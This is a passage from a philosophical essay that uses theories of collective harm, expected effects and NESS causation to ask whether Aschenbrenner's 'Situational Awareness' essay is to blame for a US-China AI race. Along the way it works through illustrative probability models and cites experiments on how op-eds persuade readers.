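Suppose instead that one load is enough to flood the island and that Tom is the only person who shovels. A neighbour stands behind him with a full barrow and will tip it in only if Tom doesn't shovel. Robinson drowns either way, so Tom makes no difference to the outcome. But Tom alone drowns him, and since the neighbour has done nothing, Tom has nobody to share the blame with. A hired killer is often in the same position, since his client would have hired someone else. Premise 1 would clear the killer of blame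 for the death, which most people will take as a reason to doubt the premise.

Defenders of the essay often move from the claim that others had already said it to the claim that someone else would have said it, perhaps because a long list of earlier speeches makes a later substitute look certain. Anyone can check the first claim against the record, but the second is a prediction about what would have happened in 2024 without the essay. Neither claim is enough to establish premise 2.

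An old idea may still need a more persuasive advocate. Sam Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" had not led to a commission's recommendation in seven years. A substitute also has to write at about the same time, ask for roughly the same thing and be trusted by the same readers. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and had Ivanka Trump's endorsement. Somebody would surely have published a long essay about AGI and China in 2024, but it is much less certain that this person would have asked for a government project or reached the same people. A substitute might also have written an essay that critics of the race would have much preferred, one that kept the advice about locking down the laboratories but left out the China chapter.

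### How finely to describe what happened

Whether an outcome was overdetermined depends on how we describe it. Barry and Øverland imagine two arsonists, Al and Jonathan, who each light a fire to burn down Martin's house. Al's fire gets there first, and Jonathan's burns nothing. If we describe the outcome as the house burning down, neither man was needed, but if we describe it as the particular fire that consumed the house that night, Al alone caused it.

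They treat the lake in the same way. Suppose forty loads are enough to flood the island. If the fifty-one people tip their waste in one after another, from the same distance, the first forty loads flood the island and the last eleven contribute nothing to Robinson's death. If everyone tips at the same instant, all fifty-one contribute, but only 40/51 of each load, or about 78 per cent, is needed and the rest is surplus. Either way, the apparent overdetermination disappears once the description is fine enough.

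If the outcome is described only as "a race between the United States and China over AI", the essay was clearly not needed to produce it. Premise 2 requires a more detailed description, one that includes the race's timing and cost, and whether each government was after AGI or a larger share of the market for chips and software. The race described in that detail could well have depended on one widely read essay.

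But if finer descriptions are always allowed, the critic wins too easily, because every act makes a difference to something. Petersson, following the philosopher David Lewis, points out that a cool breeze may nudge a bullet, so that without the breeze the victim would have died a minutely different death. If any change makes it a different death, the breeze helped to kill him. We don't normally talk like this. People can disagree about exactly when and how the Second World War began without doubting that they are arguing about the same war. Lewis thought that ordinary language has no fixed rule for how much delay or alteration turns one event into another, and that we usually ignore tiny differences. If the essay made a congressional aide late for lunch, it changed some detail of Washington's later history, but nobody should blame Aschenbrenner for that.

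We can't settle from language alone which differences count, so we need a moral test. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft written after his book, Parfit (1988) argues that I harm you, in the morally relevant sense, only if my act is worse for you. Suppose two men shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each bullet made his death slightly different, but killing is wrong only if it shortens a life, and neither bullet did. Parfit has a good argument that causing a death to be different isn't enough to make someone a killer. A doctor who saves a patient's life causes him to die at another time and in another way, and she has obviously not killed him.

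By this test, the exact wording of the commission's recommendation matters only if it did some damage itself, for instance by alarming officials in Beijing. The date matters if an earlier start leaves people less time to learn how to control the systems. Aschenbrenner can't easily dismiss the difference in timing, since a few months are not trivial on his own account of the stakes.

The same test can also favour him. In the poisoning case, Parfit thought that the shooter cost the victim a few minutes of life but also spared him a painful death, which outweighed the loss. Likewise, someone who shows that the essay sped up American work on AGI still has to show that it made things worse overall, counting any laboratory that guarded its secrets because of the essay and any safety gained from a longer American lead.

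Even a careful chronology of the race could miss one kind of difference an essay can make. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, notes that "it makes no difference" can mean that an act changes nothing at all, or only that the outcome will occur with or without it. He argues that an act can bring an outcome closer, or make it more secure, even when the outcome would have occurred anyway. With fifty-one loads on the way and forty needed, eleven people could change their minds and Robinson would still drown. Without Tom, only ten could. Similarly, another prominent advocate of racing might make the race harder to call off without making it start a day sooner. Gunnemyr's argument requires a real possibility that the outcome won't occur, so it can't apply to decisions already made. And if nobody ever tries to call off the race, it is hard to point to anyone who is worse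 off because of the added difficulty. But people have been trying. The two governments have been considering regular talks on AI, and those who want the talks have to argue against everyone who has called them naive.

### The case for premise 1

Barry and Øverland's "sceptic" thinks that Tom has no reason to keep a redundant load out of the lake. The sceptic argues that we object to such acts because they tend to leave people worse off or put them at risk. When Robinson will drown whatever Tom does, and Tom knows this, shovelling leaves nobody worse off and gets Tom his valuables. This argument rests on a general view, which Barry and Øverland quote from the philosopher Frank Jackson, that "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes".

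Jackson also argues against condemning both of the men who fire at once. If one of them holds his fire, the other still kills the victim, so the only thing that changes is who did the killing. Someone who thinks this matters seems to care more about not being a killer himself than about the victim. Jackson's argument is aimed at consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their results are and are supposed to have no special interest in who performs them.

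Petersson thinks a consequentialist can still fault each shot. Each one sets off a process that will kill the victim unless something else kills him first, and one could count that tendency against the shot even when it makes no difference in the end. He argues only that people who condemn both shooters on these grounds are committed to this view, not that it is right. The view gives a reason to treat the two men alike, but it won't persuade a sceptic, who will ask why a tendency should matter when it leaves nobody worse off.

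Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied this way of thinking to climate change in "It's Not My Fault" (2005). He considered driving a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday purely for fun, and compared it to pouring a quart of water into a river about to flood from torrential rain. According to Barry and Øverland, he explored Jackson's view sympathetically but did not endorse it. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defended the conclusion about driving outright, arguing that people have no moral requirement to avoid emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas just for enjoyment. They distinguished this from more radical claims.

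The comparison with driving suits most writers of race rhetoric quite well, since an op-ed that four hundred people skim adds about as little to the race as one drive adds to global warming. It suits Aschenbrenner less well, because essays differ in their effects far more than litres of petrol do. A litre warms the planet about equally whoever burns it, but some essays have thousands of times as much influence as others, and his was among the few that people in power are known to have passed around. Even a reader who agrees with Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong about the Sunday drive can therefore think that this essay made a difference.

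Most people still feel that Tom does something wrong when he adds his load, even when they know it is redundant. The sceptic can explain this feeling away as habit, since we associate dumping waste in lakes with drownings so strongly that we condemn it even in the rare case where it hurts nobody. Or the feeling may come from doubt we can't put aside. The story stipulates that Tom knows his load is redundant, but in real life people hardly ever know this, and someone who might be making the difference has an ordinary reason to stop. Jackson makes the same point about the two gunmen, neither of whom could be certain that the other would hit.

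Barry and Øverland concede that these explanations would be hard to resist if nobody could give a positive account of what Tom does wrong. Petersson thinks Jackson exaggerates how rare the real cases are. When the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed, each crew could perhaps have said truthfully that the fish would have vanished just as fast without its trawler. Few of us would accept that excuse, and it isn't obvious that habit or doubt explains why.

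The explanation from doubt doesn't help Aschenbrenner, whether or not it helps Tom, because in June 2024 he did not know that his essay would be redundant. Even if the sceptic is right about people who know that they make no difference, she has not yet given a reason to excuse an author who had to guess. She could still hold that he isn't to blame for the race if it turns out that he changed nothing, which is all that premise 1 claims.

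Parfit is the most notable convert to the sceptics' view. In his book he had called it a mistake to consider only the effects of each particular act when people do harm together, but in the 1988 draft he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the two gunmen together harm their victim and together act wrongly, but that neither acted wrongly if we judge each man's act by what it actually changed. Yet he did not conclude that they were blameless. If each meant to kill and had no idea that the other was about to fire, both attempted murder, and Parfit saw no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer. If they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each had also made a difference by agreeing, since neither would have gone ahead without the other's promise. An author can therefore cite Parfit on what a redundant act changes, but his view offers very little help on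 blame.

### Who pays for the rescue

Barry and Øverland point out a problem with the sceptic's position, though they don't try to refute it. Suppose it becomes possible to save Robinson, but the rescue would impose a heavy loss on each of the people who shovelled. It seems permissible to make them bear that loss, even though we could demand much less of a passer-by. Yet how much we may force a person to bear usually depends on how much that person was morally required to bear. If Tom had no duty to keep his load out of the lake, it is hard to see why we may treat him any differently from the passer-by.

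The sceptic can accept this and say that Tom owes no more than a stranger does, which few people will believe. Or she can say that he does owe more, but then she has to explain why, if he did nothing wrong. She might point to the valuables he dug up and say that people who profit from a disaster should help pay to end it. That would explain some of the debt, but not why a man who dug and found nothing should also pay before the passer-by does.

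If the race is harmful, the closest equivalent to a rescue would be an attempt to slow it down. Somebody would have to spend time and money, and risk their reputation, arguing for talks, and some of the people who had called for racing would have to admit in public that they had been wrong. Many critics think that people who wrote race rhetoric owe more of this work than a dentist in Ohio who never wrote about China. A defender who relies only on premise 1 has to say that Aschenbrenner owes no more than the dentist, at least if the essay changed nothing. That position isn't absurd, but it is much harder to accept than the claim that one more essay did no harm.

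### The essay and the four outcomes

The 2022 export controls are the easiest of the four outcomes to judge. They came before Aschenbrenner's essay, so no theory of blame is needed to clear him of them. Later decisions about the controls are a separate matter, but in those the government went against his advice.

General belief in a rivalry with China over AI was also in place by June 2024. Unlike the controls, a belief lasts only if people sustain it, and this one could have faded if everyone had stopped repeating it. The essay helped to sustain it, but many others were doing more than enough without the author's help. In this case his contribution really was redundant, and whether that excuses him depends on whether premise 1 is true.

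The commission's call for a state AGI programme fits more than one of the stories. A call for some large government effort on AI was probably coming whatever he wrote, but a call that same year for a programme to acquire AGI may have depended on him. Or, like Bill, he may have persuaded people whom somebody else would have persuaded within the year, or, like Ben, he may have arrived when they already agreed. We can't tell from the evidence which of these happened. Even if the essay was needed, under Parfit's test it matters whether anyone was worse off as a result. Congress had not funded such a programme by May 2026, so any harm from the recommendation would have to have come in some other way, most plausibly through the impression it made in Beijing.

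Redundancy is weakest as an excuse for the pace and terms of later policy. Parfit imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in a desert. If the cart is already full, another pint spills and helps nobody. If it isn't full, each pint gives every man a little more to drink, however many other people have poured. Haste and hostility are more like the cart that isn't full. American policy kept changing in both directions after June 2024, as officials dropped safety rules but also sold China more chips, so Washington had evidently not reached a point where further argument could have no effect. Whatever the essay added to the haste therefore came on top of what others had contributed, though Aschenbrenner's defenders can reasonably say that the amount was small.

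## The chance that one essay tips a policy

A critic can accept the sceptic's main idea, that an act matters morally only because of the difference it makes, and still judge Aschenbrenner by the difference he should have expected his essay to make, because he could not know in June 2024 whether it would be redundant.

The expected effect of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people has an expected effect of one death. In these terms, premise 1 becomes the claim that a person is to blame for an act only if its expected effect, on the evidence she had, was harmful. We blame a driver who speeds through a red light even if the crossing turns out to be empty and she affects no one, and the revised premise allows this. The revision also makes premise 2 much less useful to a defender, because even proof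 that the essay did not change the course of the race would not show how likely it was, in June 2024, to change something.

### Chickens in crates of 25

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*. He imagines a butcher who sells too many chickens to notice any particular sale, but who orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. The farm then raises and kills another 25 birds in miserable conditions. Most customers therefore make no difference to any chicken. But a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so her expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale.

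The result is the same for any order size, not just 25. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, each customer has a 1 in T chance of causing the deaths of T birds, so the expected effect is still one death. Kagan gives a general version for a harm with a single trigger. If n people together cause harm B and gain benefits g, each person's expected harm is B/n and her benefit is g/n. So if the harm exceeds the benefit for the group, the expected harm also exceeds the benefit for each member.

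He then corrects an oversimplification. Suppose that 67 people buy chickens in one day. The 50th customer triggers the second order, but if she had stayed at home, the next customer would have triggered it, and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. So none of the 67 made a difference. If exactly 50 people had bought chickens, all 50 would have made a difference, because if any one of them had stayed at home, the butcher would have ordered only one crate. An act is pivotal if, given what everyone else does, it decides whether the outcome occurs. Whether a purchase is pivotal depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. A customer who has no idea what the total will be still has a 1 in 25 chance of being pivotal.

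The correction also matters for authors, because a historian can't establish the essay's influence just by asking what a commissioner read last before she changed her mind. The last text made no difference if the earlier ones would have been enough to persuade her. If everything she read was only just enough, she would not have changed her mind without the first text either.

Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to some purchases of chicken. In his example, a customer has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, so she knows that her purchase won't matter and its expected harm is zero. He sets aside the possibility that she will encourage other people to eat chicken, though he says that such effects are "often significant, and may be decisive". They are a side issue for a shopper, but an essay has practically all its effects by influencing what other people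 think and do.

### Slack between readers and policy

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, denies that people are usually as ignorant as Kagan's customer. He describes Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he'll print 25,000 for the next, so the 18,001st sale is a tipping point that adds 5,000 shirts. Anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that each customer has far less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering this increase, and that the expected effect of a purchase is practically nil. By Kagan's reasoning, the chance would be 1 in 5,000 and the expected effect would be one shirt.

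Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like this. Some meat always goes out of date at wholesalers and supermarkets, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mostly on their land, their budgets and the price of feed, so small changes in demand don't reach them. The buffers needn't be large as long as they are reliable. Similarly, if one candidate in an election has a dependable lead, the chance that a single vote decides the result quickly becomes almost zero. He concludes that the chance of tipping an outcome depends less on how many other people are acting than on how far the outcome is from its tipping point.

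In Washington, too, the commission's 2024 report had more votes than it needed. The vote was unanimous, so if the essay persuaded only one commissioner, the report would have passed anyway. But if the essay led Kuiken to propose the AGI programme in the first place, it is much more likely to have made a difference, because a proposal needs only one person to make it.

In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the appeal to expected effects. He argues that we can be confident of being far from a tipping point only if people's behaviour is stable or easy to predict, as sales are in the example of Richard's basement business. When a social movement is urging people to change their habits, it is reasonable to be very unsure how many will, and so how far away the tipping point is. American AI policy was also unsettled and hard to predict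 after the release of ChatGPT.

Chappell adds in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the best arguments for excusing one person usually excuse the whole group. If the supply chain could absorb the lost sales from every shopper likely to give up meat, then the whole group would save no animals by giving it up, and unsurprisingly one shopper alone would save none. The same applies to race rhetoric. If corporate lobbying would have produced the same policies even had every writer who might have listened to the critics kept quiet, then the critics should direct their complaint at the lobbyists.

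Barry and Øverland grant that Kagan's argument gives people a reason not to join in when they don't know whether their contribution will matter. But it gives no such reason to Tom, who knows that his load is redundant. They also doubt that not knowing is always enough to give people this reason. A butcher who orders far more birds than he sells will lose money, so his orders stay close to his sales. Nothing similar keeps greenhouse gas emissions close to the least amount that would cause a particular harm, and if the total far exceeds that amount, each person's chance of having mattered is much lower. Race rhetoric may well exceed what was needed to tip a policy, too. A lobbyist who wants a single decision can stop once she has it, but companies kept invoking China because it also helped them with the next contract or bill.

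Expected effects also seem to be of little use to critics in cases of pre-emption, as Venkatesh points out in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*. An author who knows that a colleague would otherwise convince the same senator next week should expect to change almost nothing, even though he is the one who convinces her.

Even a real chance of doing harm may be too small to outweigh the benefits of acting. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, imagines Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV along a scenic road on Sundays just for fun. If one of her drives pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would almost certainly have pushed them over it a tiny fraction of a second later. Nefsky thinks the drive makes things worse only if global emissions peak exactly at a threshold. That is possible but very unlikely, so Lavish's fun may outweigh the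 expected harm.

Unlike the next car trip, the next comparable essay may not come for months. An author who brings a dangerous policy forward by six months does more than Lavish, who brings a threshold forward by an instant.

However, Nefsky thinks that if the chance is high enough to make Lavish's trips wrong, it will make too many other people's trips wrong as well. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, hardly ever travels, and occasionally drives her grandmother's old car to the woods to hike. Her trip can produce the same emissions as one of Lavish's and give her the same pleasure. The two trips then get the same verdict under an expected-effect test, but hardly anyone thinks Green does something wrong.

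Critics of race rhetoric face the same difficulty. A careful analyst who accurately reports that Chinese laboratories are catching up may be as likely to tip a policy as a pundit who exaggerates their progress to please a sponsor. If we count only the expected effect on the race, the two would be equally at fault. A critic can reply that officials benefit from accurate information, which is a good reason to blame the analyst less. But accurate information may also lead officials to race, so the critic can't assume that the benefit always outweighs the harm.

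A tiny chance of a huge effect can matter a great deal. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell calls the mistake of ignoring such chances "rounding to zero". Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, objected to two essays that had advised utilitarians to ignore very tiny chances, because utilitarians who took this advice would have no reason to vote, support a revolutionary movement or contribute to many other public goods. We therefore need at least a rough idea of how tiny an author's chance is.

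### Twenty other voices

Suppose that a government will adopt a policy if at least ten voices persuade it, and that twenty people other than our author are arguing for the policy. Assume for now that his essay would persuade. It is then pivotal if exactly nine of the others persuade too. If eight or fewer do, the essay can't bring the total up to ten, and if ten or more do, the government adopts the policy anyway. If each of the others succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that exactly nine succeed is

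167,960 × p⁹ × (1 − p)¹¹

where 167,960 is the number of ways to pick nine voices out of twenty.

| Chance that each other voice persuades | Chance that the essay is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 0.00046 |
| 0.9 | 0.00000065 |

If each of the other voices is as likely to fail as to succeed, the essay has about a one in six chance of tipping the policy. If each succeeds nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about one in 1.5 million. People who say that Washington was already full of talk about an AI race are assuming something close to the bottom row, and an author who knew that row described his situation would have a very good excuse.

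But an author doesn't know which row he is in. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that the field is crowded, with p at 0.9, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to an open field, with p at 0.5. His chance of being pivotal is then about 0.01 × 0.16, or 0.0016, and almost all of it comes from the case he considers unlikely. That is about one in 600, some 2,500 times the figure in the bottom row. For the two cases to contribute equally, he would have to put the chance of an open field at about one in 250,000, and hardly anyone can be that sure of anything about Washington.

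So an author needs to be almost certain, not just think it probable, that others have already said it all, at least if the stakes are high. Suppose a war would kill a million people, and the policy would raise the chance of that war by one percentage point. With a 0.0016 chance of tipping the policy, the essay would cause 16 deaths in expectation, which an author could not justify if he only hoped to entertain his readers.

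On these numbers, Kagan and Budolfson can both be right. Somebody who has no idea what p is, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, should also consider every number of successes from 0 to 20 equally likely. The chance of exactly nine is then 1/21, or about 0.048, which matches Kagan's 1/n for twenty-one voices. An author who knows that p is 0.9 should use the near-zero figure, as Budolfson would expect. Real authors are between these two cases, because they know something about the field but not the exact value of p.

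Aschenbrenner could be very confident that Washington would go on treating China as a rival in AI whether or not he published. He had much less reason to expect that an official body would soon ask for a state programme to build AGI, since years of talk had not produced such a request. That history might even have persuaded him that officials would never listen. He would then have had a fairly good excuse too, because an essay is hardly ever pivotal when almost nobody else is persuasive, as the top row of the table shows. But this excuse, that the policy was unlikely even with his essay, is the opposite of the usual one, and it is odd coming from a man who had forecast a government AGI project.

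These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many persuasive voices it takes to change American AI policy. A real essay may also fail to persuade. If it has only a one in ten chance of persuading anyone, every figure in the right-hand column shrinks to a tenth. That reduces the author's blame, but much less than certainty about the field would.

### When the voices influence one another

The model's least realistic assumption is that each voice succeeds or fails independently. People who write about AI and China read each other, and events such as the release of ChatGPT affect all their readers at once.

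Suppose that each of the twenty others still has a 0.9 chance of persuading on average, but that the chance depends on the political mood. The mood is hawkish 90 percent of the time, and each then has a 0.95 chance. The rest of the time Washington is busy with something else, and each has only a 0.45 chance. The essay's chance of being pivotal then rises roughly 27,000-fold, from 0.00000065 to about 0.018. An author who counts on the others to make him redundant has to consider that whatever stops one of them from persuading may stop many.

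A shared mood can also make an essay less likely to matter. Suppose the mood is equally likely to give every voice a 0.9 chance of persuading or every voice a 0.1 chance. Each voice still persuades half the time on average, but the essay's chance of tipping the policy falls from 0.16 to about 0.00003. Nearly all of the others then succeed or nearly all of them fail, so exactly nine very rarely succeed.

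Essays influence other writers as well as officials. Suppose that two of the writers who would otherwise have failed borrow the essay's arguments and succeed. The essay is then pivotal if seven, eight or nine of the others would have persuaded the government without it. With p at 0.5, this raises its chance of being pivotal from 0.16 to 0.35. With p at 0.9, it makes almost no difference, because the number who succeed is almost never that low. An essay can also discourage other writers. A colleague who was about to make the same case may decide there's no longer any need, which offsets some of the essay's effect. "Situational Awareness" seems to have prompted much more discussion than it discouraged, so the model probably understates its chance of mattering wherever the outcome was still uncertain.

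### Experiments on op-eds and news stories

All of this assumes that published writing can change minds, which researchers have tested. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,567 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and 2,169 people they classed as elites, including journalists, academics and congressional staff. They randomly assigned people to read one of five op-eds or none, then compared the groups' opinions on the policies discussed. Reading an op-ed moved people towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted for at least a month. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts, and the elites moved slightly less than the public.

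These are large effects for a few minutes' reading. They also suggest that one more text can matter even when people have already heard a lot about a subject. The people who read no op-ed were still following the news and talking to their friends, so the researchers measured what one op-ed adds to everything else people read and hear.

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, studied what happens when several outlets write about the same subject at once. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Small groups of these outlets agreed to publish stories on a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, Americans wrote about 13,000 more Twitter posts on that policy area than they would have otherwise, an increase equal to about 63 per cent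 of an ordinary day's posts on the subject.

The op-ed experiment is the better guide to how an essay affects an official who reads it, since some of its elite participants worked in Congress. But the researchers put the op-eds in front of people, whereas an official has to find time for a very long essay, and most won't. Officials who specialize in China or technology have also thought about the subject for years and have positions to defend, so they are probably harder to persuade than survey respondents. However, many officials had no settled view about AGI in 2024, and those who read the essay spent far longer on its arguments than people spend on an op-ed.

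Getting from an opinion to a policy is harder. A shift of half a point on a seven-point scale will change the decision of an official who was nearly undecided, but not of one who was firmly for or against. We can learn even less about decisions from the news experiment, because tweeting about immigration doesn't change immigration law. But the experiment does support the idea that writers prompt other people to speak up. King and his colleagues coordinated several outlets, so we can't use their figure for a single essay. An essay that many prominent people share may be closer to their set-up than one that nobody mentions.

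Together, the experiments strongly suggest that an essay like Aschenbrenner's had at least some chance of persuading someone. They don't show how many officials it would persuade or whether that would be enough to tip a policy.

### If the warning was sound

An author who has a real chance of tipping a policy may tip it the right way. Suppose the policy would lower the chance of a terrible war by one percentage point instead of raising it, perhaps because a long American lead would deter an attack. The same 0.0016 chance of tipping the policy would then save 16 lives in expectation. A higher chance of tipping the policy gives an author more reason to judge its effects correctly, but it isn't evidence about what those effects are.

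If someone thinks the policy is 60 per cent likely to raise the risk and 40 per cent likely to lower it by the same amount, the expected effect is 0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 16, or about three deaths instead of 16. Doubt about whether a race is bad therefore weakens the case against an author even if his influence was large.

In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell complains that people constantly confuse doubt about which outcome is better with doubt about their influence. His libertarian friends tell him that voting is pointless because one vote makes no difference. When he shows them that this is a mistake, they fall back on saying that nobody can be sure which candidate is better. That uncertainty would be just as good a reason to stay home if one's vote were certain to decide the election. Chappell advises them to start with that argument and drop the claim that votes don't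 matter.

Aschenbrenner's defenders would find it hard to show that he could have been almost certain his essay would change nothing. It is easier to point out that many informed people share his view that an American lead is safer than a Chinese one. To fault him on expected effects, a critic has to argue that the evidence in June 2024 supported the opposite view, or at least that he should have been less sure. His confidence doesn't settle the matter, since people can be confident without good reason.

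The critic also has to count every policy the essay could have tipped, and the chances differ between them. Many people in Washington were calling for victory over China, but far fewer were calling for AI companies to guard their secrets against spies or for a big effort on alignment. The more common we think race rhetoric already was, the less harm the essay could be expected to do by adding to it, and the more its other advice matters to the overall verdict. But a neglected proposal may also have been too far from adoption for one essay to tip it. The commission's specific actions on AGI left out both security and alignment, which suggests that both were that far off.

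### Where there may be no threshold

The example of ten voices has a clear threshold, as do some real decisions, such as a Senate vote on a bill. But no single vote or signature turned rivalry over AI into a race, and it may be impossible to say how much hostility would rule out an agreement with China. If there is no such threshold, it isn't clear what an author has a chance of tipping.

Kagan argues that there is always such a point in cases involving people's experiences. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds so little current that the victim supposedly can't feel the difference. With every switch off, the victim says he is in no pain. If no switch changed how he felt, he would give the same answer after each one, including the last. But with all thousand on, he is in agony. So at least one switch, and probably many, must change how he feels, and anyone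 who flips a switch risks flipping one of those.

Nefsky is not convinced that every collective harm works like this. *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) holds that an individual act sometimes has no chance of making a difference, and sometimes has a chance so small that it is practically zero. Chappell argues in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that such cases are always misdescribed. Either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and the expected effect is much the same. One of Nefsky's examples is a fish population that loses its "healthy" ability to replenish itself. Chappell thinks that only the word "healthy" is vague, and that there is a precise fact about how well the fish reproduce after each catch, even if nobody knows when to stop calling them healthy.

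His reply works well for much of what people mean by a race. "Race" is a vague word, but we can count the money governments spend, the months developers set aside for testing and the meetings between American and Chinese officials. We can ask whether an essay was likely to add a billion dollars to a budget or take a week off a safety review, even if we don't know when a rivalry becomes a race. His reply is harder to apply to trust. If a Chinese official reads one more American essay that calls a safety treaty "fanciful", there may be no fact about whether he trusts Washington any less, or whether a deal that was possible before he read it is still possible.

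Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. Tiefensee (2022) argues against the common assumption that the same solution works whether or not there is a precise threshold. She thinks harms without one pose very different moral problems, unless some specific and probably unlikely assumptions about causation and decisions under indeterminacy are true. If she is right, a critic can't apply the calculation for twenty voices to something like trust between governments. If it is indeterminate whether the harm would have occurred without the essay, p is not merely unknown, because there is no definite event for it to be the probability of.

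*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, proposes a different basis for criticism. Its central claim is that we have a reason not to make a harm more secure, even if our act neither decides whether the harm occurs nor changes its probability in any straightforward way. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. The claim is close to Gunnemyr's point that an act can make a bad outcome harder to prevent, but it also covers harms that have no threshold. On this view, an author would have some reason to leave out the word "fanciful" if it made distrust a little more entrenched.

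It is hard to say how strong that reason is. Expected effects have their problems, but they let us compare a 0.0016 chance of disaster with the value of an honest warning. There is no agreed way to weigh a slight gain in the security of a harm against anything else. A critic may prefer to claim that an author can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2023) defends this kind of view in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*.

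## Contributing to a race without changing its course

Premise 1 says that a person is to blame for an outcome only if her act made a difference to it. Much of its appeal comes from the belief that an act doesn't cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, and that nobody deserves blame for something she didn't cause. But an act can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Bill broke the shop window even though Ben's stone would have broken it a moment later. A critic who wants to build on this needs a test of causation that redundant contributions can pass, and a reason to think that passing it matters morally.

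### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Richard Wright, a legal scholar, considers two people who independently start fires, each big enough to destroy the same house. The fires merge and burn it down. Neither person made a difference to the outcome, so under a test that requires a cause to make a difference, neither person caused the destruction. Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test avoids this result by counting a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

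Gunnemyr breaks the test into four requirements. Tom, one of the fifty-one people who shovelled waste into the lake where Robinson drowned, meets all of them if forty equal loads are enough to flood the island and everyone tips at the same moment:

1. Tom's load belongs to a set of conditions. We can choose the set, so take his load, any thirty-nine of the others, the height of the island and the level of the lake that morning.
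2. Everything in the set really happened.
3. It all happened before Robinson drowned.
4. The set is enough to drown him, and without Tom's load it would not be. Forty loads flood the island and thirty-nine don't.

We choose forty of the fifty-one loads because Tom's load isn't necessary in a set of all fifty-one, where the other fifty would be enough. Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, considers the same choice for climate change. If we use a single set of everyone's emissions, nobody's emissions are necessary, and climate change has no causes. She finds that "utterly implausible" and divides the big set into smaller ones, each just large enough to produce the effect. There are about 37 billion ways to choose the other thirty-nine loads in Tom's set, and he needs only one of them to pass the test.

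If Tom whistled while he shovelled, the whistling would still fail the test, because any set of conditions that includes it and is enough to flood the island would be enough without it. A load tipped after Robinson has drowned also fails, because it comes too late.

A person can cause harm by accident without being to blame for it. Gunnemyr describes a theory by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees on which people are morally responsible for an outcome if their act passes the NESS test, they acted intentionally, and they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being responsible. If this is right, premise 1 is false. Aschenbrenner published his essay on purpose and could have left out the China chapter, so his responsibility for any particular outcome would depend mainly on whether the essay passes the test. The theory also covers praise. Unlike premise 1, it would allow admirers who think the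 race is good to credit him with helping to bring it about even if it would have happened without him.

### What would have to be true of the essay

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a state AGI programme is the best outcome to test. The essay contributed to it only if someone involved in the decision had read the essay or picked up its argument from someone who had. The argument must also have helped persuade her, which it can't have done if she had already made up her mind, and she must have acted on it before the commission finished its report that autumn.

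Suppose five things influenced a commissioner to propose the programme: the essay, a classified briefing, a witness at a hearing, a conversation with an executive and a colleague's memo. Any three would have been enough, but two would not. The essay and any two of the others are therefore a sufficient set, and the set would not be sufficient without the essay. The essay passes the test, although she would have made the same proposal without it.

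A critic who relies on the NESS test therefore doesn't have to show that the commission would have acted differently without the essay. She still has to show that the essay persuaded someone who influenced what the commission did, which the record makes likely but doesn't prove.

The essay more easily passes the test as a cause of the general belief in a rivalry with China, which it helped to sustain, but so do thousands of op-eds and speeches. The test does not measure how much each one contributed, so an op-ed that convinced one reader counts as a cause just as "Situational Awareness" does.

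The comparison with the lake is also imperfect. Forty loads of soil raise the water regardless of what anyone thinks, but no number of essays guarantees that a commissioner will agree. A sufficient set would also have to include her temperament, her fears and many other things that nobody can list. If she could still have decided either way with all of that in place, no set was strictly sufficient, and neither the essay nor anything else that ever persuaded anyone can pass the test. A more sensible test accepts sets that would ordinarily be enough, but then people can reasonably disagree about whether a given essay passes.

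### Ben's stone, and a late train

A more serious problem is that Ben seems to pass the test even though his stone never touched the glass. His throw, his good aim, the weight of his stone and the intact window in front of him as he let go were all present before the glass broke. Together these conditions would ordinarily be enough to break a window, and without the throw they wouldn't be.

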